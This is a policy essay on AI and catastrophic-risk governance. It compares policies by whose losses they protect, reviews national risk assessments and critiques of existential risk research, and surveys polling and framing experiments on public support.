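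SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. This puts little burden on them and gives outsiders a chance to notice danger, though a company can report a problem without fixing it. The EU's ban on social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated areas of life, helps democratic institutions most. It may also make a lasting tyranny slightly harder to establish, but its exemption for national security weakens it in the area where a would-be dictator would most likely start.

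Members of an industry group formed in 2009 screen orders for synthetic DNA, but the screening is less effective if attackers can buy from a supplier outside the group. In November, the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions, though there is no known way to verify compliance. If both sides keep to it, it probably does more to protect civilisation than to protect the species, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It may also help democracy a little by keeping officers in a position to refuse orders.

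| Policy | Developer | State's independence | Democratic institutions | Civilisation | Species | Long-term potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Better | Depends on rivals | Worse without outside oversight | Worse if rivals speed up | Worse if rivals speed up | Worse if rivals speed up |
| Limits on chip exports to China | Better for AI developers, worse for chip makers | Better if the lead lasts | Little change | Depends on use of the lead | Depends on use of the lead | Depends on use of the lead |
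| SB 53 | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| EU ban on social scoring | Slightly worse | Little change | Better | Little change | Little change | Slightly better |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little change | Better | Little change | Better | Better | Better |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Little change | Better if both comply | Slightly better | Better if both comply | Slightly better if both comply | Better if both comply |

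## Who chooses the unit and how the choice affects public support

When a government scores dangers against a list of values, officials usually write the list. In Denmark, the emergency management agency leads the work, according to the OECD's *National Risk Assessments*, a review of twenty countries. In Finland, groups of civil servants in the ministries write the scenarios.

Under ISO 31000, an organisation analyses risk against its own objectives, so in a company a few directors may decide whether outsiders' deaths count. Lidén (2021) points out in *Nordic Noir* that this becomes a problem when the "organisation" is a whole country. Ten million people cannot meet to agree on their objectives as a company's directors can.

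In research on threats to humanity, a few scholars and donors have had most of the influence. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations by May 2021 for the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk, compared with 24 for one of the few papers that proposed a different approach. By the end of 2021, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and over $14 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. These totals are five years old, and governments have since begun to fund such research too. Donors may fund whatever research they like without asking voters, but other people have a legitimate interest in that choice when the results shape policies that bind them.

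### Two tests for national risk assessments

Lidén (2023), in *A better foundation for national security?*, evaluates the risk assessments of Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland on reliable knowledge and political representation. The first criterion is whether the analysts have good enough grounds for their claims about the dangers, and the second is whether the assessment represents the people it is supposed to protect. He concludes that the assessments are convincing correctives to how politicians and civil society see risk, but not reliable or representative enough to define the scope and priorities of national security policy as a whole.

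Before 2020, when the public worried mostly about terrorism, risk analysts in Sweden, Denmark and Norway ranked a pandemic as the top risk. But they had influenza in mind and did not foresee lockdowns. At about the same time, Finland's analysts expected a pandemic to do less harm than a terrorist attack. A reliable method should not produce such different results for neighbouring countries with similar populations and health services.

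All five countries limit their assessments to events on or near their own territory, and Denmark leaves out Greenland and the Faroe Islands. They generally consider only what could happen within about five years. The Finnish assessment explicitly excludes the future security of the Earth and its population. In most of these countries, the values listed in the assessment also differ from those the government states elsewhere. Iceland's national security policy names democracy, human rights, equal rights and disarmament, whereas its risk assessment measures harm to lives and health, the environment, property and the functioning of society.

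Lidén (2021), in *National Risk Assessments*, quotes a similar complaint by Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, who studied the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments in 2012. They found that experts make claims to protection "on behalf of the civil population, but not by the civil population". *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment* also criticizes the British assessment, calling it a valuable rule of thumb that will remain flawed until the government deals with nine limitations.

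Officials can reply that they work for elected ministers, who can ignore them, and that few citizens could judge how a solar storm would affect the power grid. That is a fair defence of an assessment that helps a county decide how many generators to buy. The defence is much weaker for the running case, because an assessment with these limits might leave out superhuman AI and would count only the country's own dead. A minister who cited it in favour of the fast national programme would be relying on a scope chosen for a different purpose.

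### The dispute over existential risk research

Cremer and Kemp argue that a moral outlook they call the techno-utopian approach has shaped how researchers define and study existential risk. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value the chance for people to become something beyond human. Total utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of well-being, so they count each additional happy life as a gain. Strong longtermists believe that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

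Few people hold all three views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. Of the 760 members who answered a 2007 World Transhumanist Association survey, 90% were men. Yet the outlook affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom, for example, puts permanent stagnation in the same category as extinction.

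Toby Ord deliberately leaves humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants people to make the world safe first and then work out together what their potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to a potential they haven't defined. A transhumanist considers slower technological progress a danger, while others see danger in faster progress. A government has to choose between these views before any Long Reflection takes place.

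"Democratising Risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) recommends studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of which futures are good, and putting policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. It bases part of its case on a mathematical result that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than groups of better but similar problem-solvers. This result supports having more kinds of people estimate probabilities. It gives weaker support for having them choose what to protect, because that question may have no correct answer.

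Defenders of the field reasonably point out that people who care unusually strongly about the distant future will be over-represented among those who study it, just as bird lovers are among ornithologists. Everyone may be better off if each group specialises in what it values most. But this argument holds only while the work remains academic. A proposal for worldwide surveillance or a halt to AI would affect everyone, so it needs the agreement of people who don't share its authors' philosophy. Defenders can answer that parliaments would have to approve such proposals anyway, which is true of laws but less so of secret government projects.

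Some readers of Cremer and Kemp's 2021 paper objected that it asserted more than it proved, especially in suggesting that bans might work as well as developing safer technologies first. Cremer and Kemp also complained that researchers rarely asked how to stop dangerous technology. That complaint applies less now, because some of the best-known people in the field call for a halt to superhuman AI.

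In their account of how colleagues received the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They said they did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold criticism against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. I see no reason to doubt them, but a junior researcher who expects to lose a grant may stay silent even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism.

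Their argument, like Hobson and Corry's objection, is stronger against using "potential" as the unit than against using extinction, which they think most people would want to avoid. They also concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct.

### Foreigners and future people

The government in the running case could hold a vote to learn what its citizens want to protect. But if the country has ten million people and everyone on Earth dies, 799 of every 800 victims will be foreigners who had no vote.

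Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they want. This has been tried at least once, in 2021, when organisers chose 100 people worldwide by lottery to discuss climate change. Such a group can tell governments what people elsewhere would accept, but no government has to follow its advice. Treaties have more force, and the verified limit would give the rival's government a say, whereas the fast programme gives foreigners none. Countries without advanced AI would still have no say in the limit unless the negotiators included them.

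Future people can't take part in decisions made now, so someone alive has to represent them, and that representative depends on the goodwill of other living people. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, but can't block a decision. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Its holder could ask for time to comment on bills.

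Longtermists can argue that democracy is itself unrepresentative, since future people, who may make up nearly all of humanity, have no vote. But a commissioner for future people who could cast one vote for each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future lives would outvote everyone alive by more than a million to one, and nobody could check whether those votes matched what future people would want. It seems wiser to give the commissioner a right to be heard, and perhaps to delay irreversible decisions, instead of votes.

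### What people say they want protected

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed Americans and Chinese between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. So even humanity's survival, the least controversial unit to protect, does not have everyone's support.

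How important people consider reducing extinction risk depends heavily on the question they are asked. In one sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Rankings of extinction varied more than random answers would have, which means that many people put it near the top and many near the bottom.

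The median estimate of the risk of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, but the median respondent said the risk would have to reach 30% or 40% to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to change this by first asking some people about a danger to a city of one million. That reduced the required risk of extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than before. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either.

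This year's polls on AI used more specific questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% said Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control. The true figures may be lower, because the institute works on AI policy and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that began in February, 41% of employed Americans said they were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI.

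Voters also seem less attached to winning the race than their leaders are. In a poll of 1,741 registered voters the same month, respondents consistently chose safety rules over keeping the American lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This is some evidence that the public would prefer the limit in the running case, though losing a lead is much milder than having to obey a rival.

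### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim about how most people compare disasters. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad.

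The participants were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The researchers assigned them at random to different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

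| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages show how many found extinction uniquely bad. In the two public samples, all the changes from the plain question were statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation, which narrowly missed significance.

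Schubert and colleagues think that people who hear the plain question focus on the victims and neglect the future. The zebra and sterilisation results fit this, because both versions take attention away from human deaths. But part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Participants who got the plain question weren't told whether the survivors recover, while those who got the reminder were told they could, and those who got the version with the very good future were told they would. Someone who assumed that civilisation would never recover could reasonably find the first difference greater. The table also leaves out participants who ranked the outcomes in another order, including a third of the students who got the plain question.

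The 86% in the last column supports Cremer and Kemp's point that people who work on existential risk differ from the public. But the public's view is not fixed. When asked the plain question, most people counted deaths, as an analyst who protects living individuals would. Adding a paragraph about a wonderful future led most to judge as an analyst who protects long-term potential would. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might lead people to agree more that extinction is uniquely bad, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to think so. However, the later course in expected value didn't change anyone's priorities, which is a reason for caution about this suggestion.

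### How warnings and wording affect support

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

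The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

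The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but they don't show that institutions can attend to both equally well. A parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The experiments also took place in 2024 and measured opinions right after a single reading, so they can't show the effect of months of coverage.

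There is little evidence on which framing of AI wins the most support. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 directly compares national-security, extinction and democracy framings, though one may exist. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is consistent with extinction's low ranking compared with healthcare and education. It is also compatible with the finding that 84% want Congress to deal with loss of control, since people can agree with a statement without acting on it.

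There is only weak evidence that framing AI oversight around national security affects public support. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for oversight ranged from 78% to 59% depending on the wording, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. But the questions may have differed in the policies they described as well as the reasons they gave, so the gap could reflect opinions about testing. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to describe the same policy to everyone and randomly vary only what it is said to protect.

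### Why popularity doesn't settle the choice

Suppose the government in the running case tests two leaflets. One warns that a rival could soon rule the country, and 60% of its readers support the fast programme. The other warns that AI could kill everyone, and 60% of its readers support the limit. The government can get a majority for either policy, but it has learned nothing about whether the inspections would work or how bad foreign rule would be. If it prints the leaflet that suits the policy it already wanted, the resulting support mostly reflects its choice of leaflet.

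A framing can be popular because of whom it leaves out. Messages about a nation's children may appeal to that nation's parents, but this doesn't make other children matter less. People may also support the right policy for a reason that later stops applying. Those who back a limit on AI to save their jobs may stop supporting it if the government offers them a generous income instead, even though the danger of losing control of AI would be the same.

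Public opinion still matters, because a limit that voters hate won't last and citizens in a democracy have a right to decide which losses they would rather risk. The government should therefore show citizens the effects on every unit, then ask them to compare the losses. For example, it could ask a citizens' assembly how many times worse extinction would be than foreign coercion, and leave the probabilities to forecasters. It should word the question in several ways, because wording affects the answers. On the earlier invented figures for the state's independence, the limit was better if extinction was more than 1.5 times as bad as coercion, so answers from 3 to 50 would all favor the limit.

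### A checklist for a published analysis

A reader can use four questions to judge somebody else's analysis of a danger:

1. *Is the unit named?* If no sentence says whose loss counts, look at what the analysts measured. An analysis that expresses every harm in lost revenue protects a company, whatever its introduction says about society.
2. *Is its loss defined?* Try the definition on an awkward case, such as a war that kills 99% of people or a coup in which nobody dies. The 2023 survey of AI researchers fails here because it combined extinction with permanent disempowerment in one question.
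3. *Who is left out?* The answer is often in the notes on scope, under territory and time period. It also helps to check who wrote the analysis and who paid for it. Leaving people out is not always a fault, since a town's flood plan needn't consider the twenty-fourth century. It is a fault if the analysts then draw conclusions for everyone. Finland's assessment at least states what it excludes.
4. *Were other units tried?* If not, the reader can often do it by keeping the analysts' probabilities and changing what counts as a loss. RAND's study, for example, asked only whether AI could kill the whole species, so a reader who cares about civilisation should go back to its nuclear and pandemic scenarios and ask what would be left. If the recommendation changes, a poll showing that the public likes the analysts' unit is not a sufficient defence.
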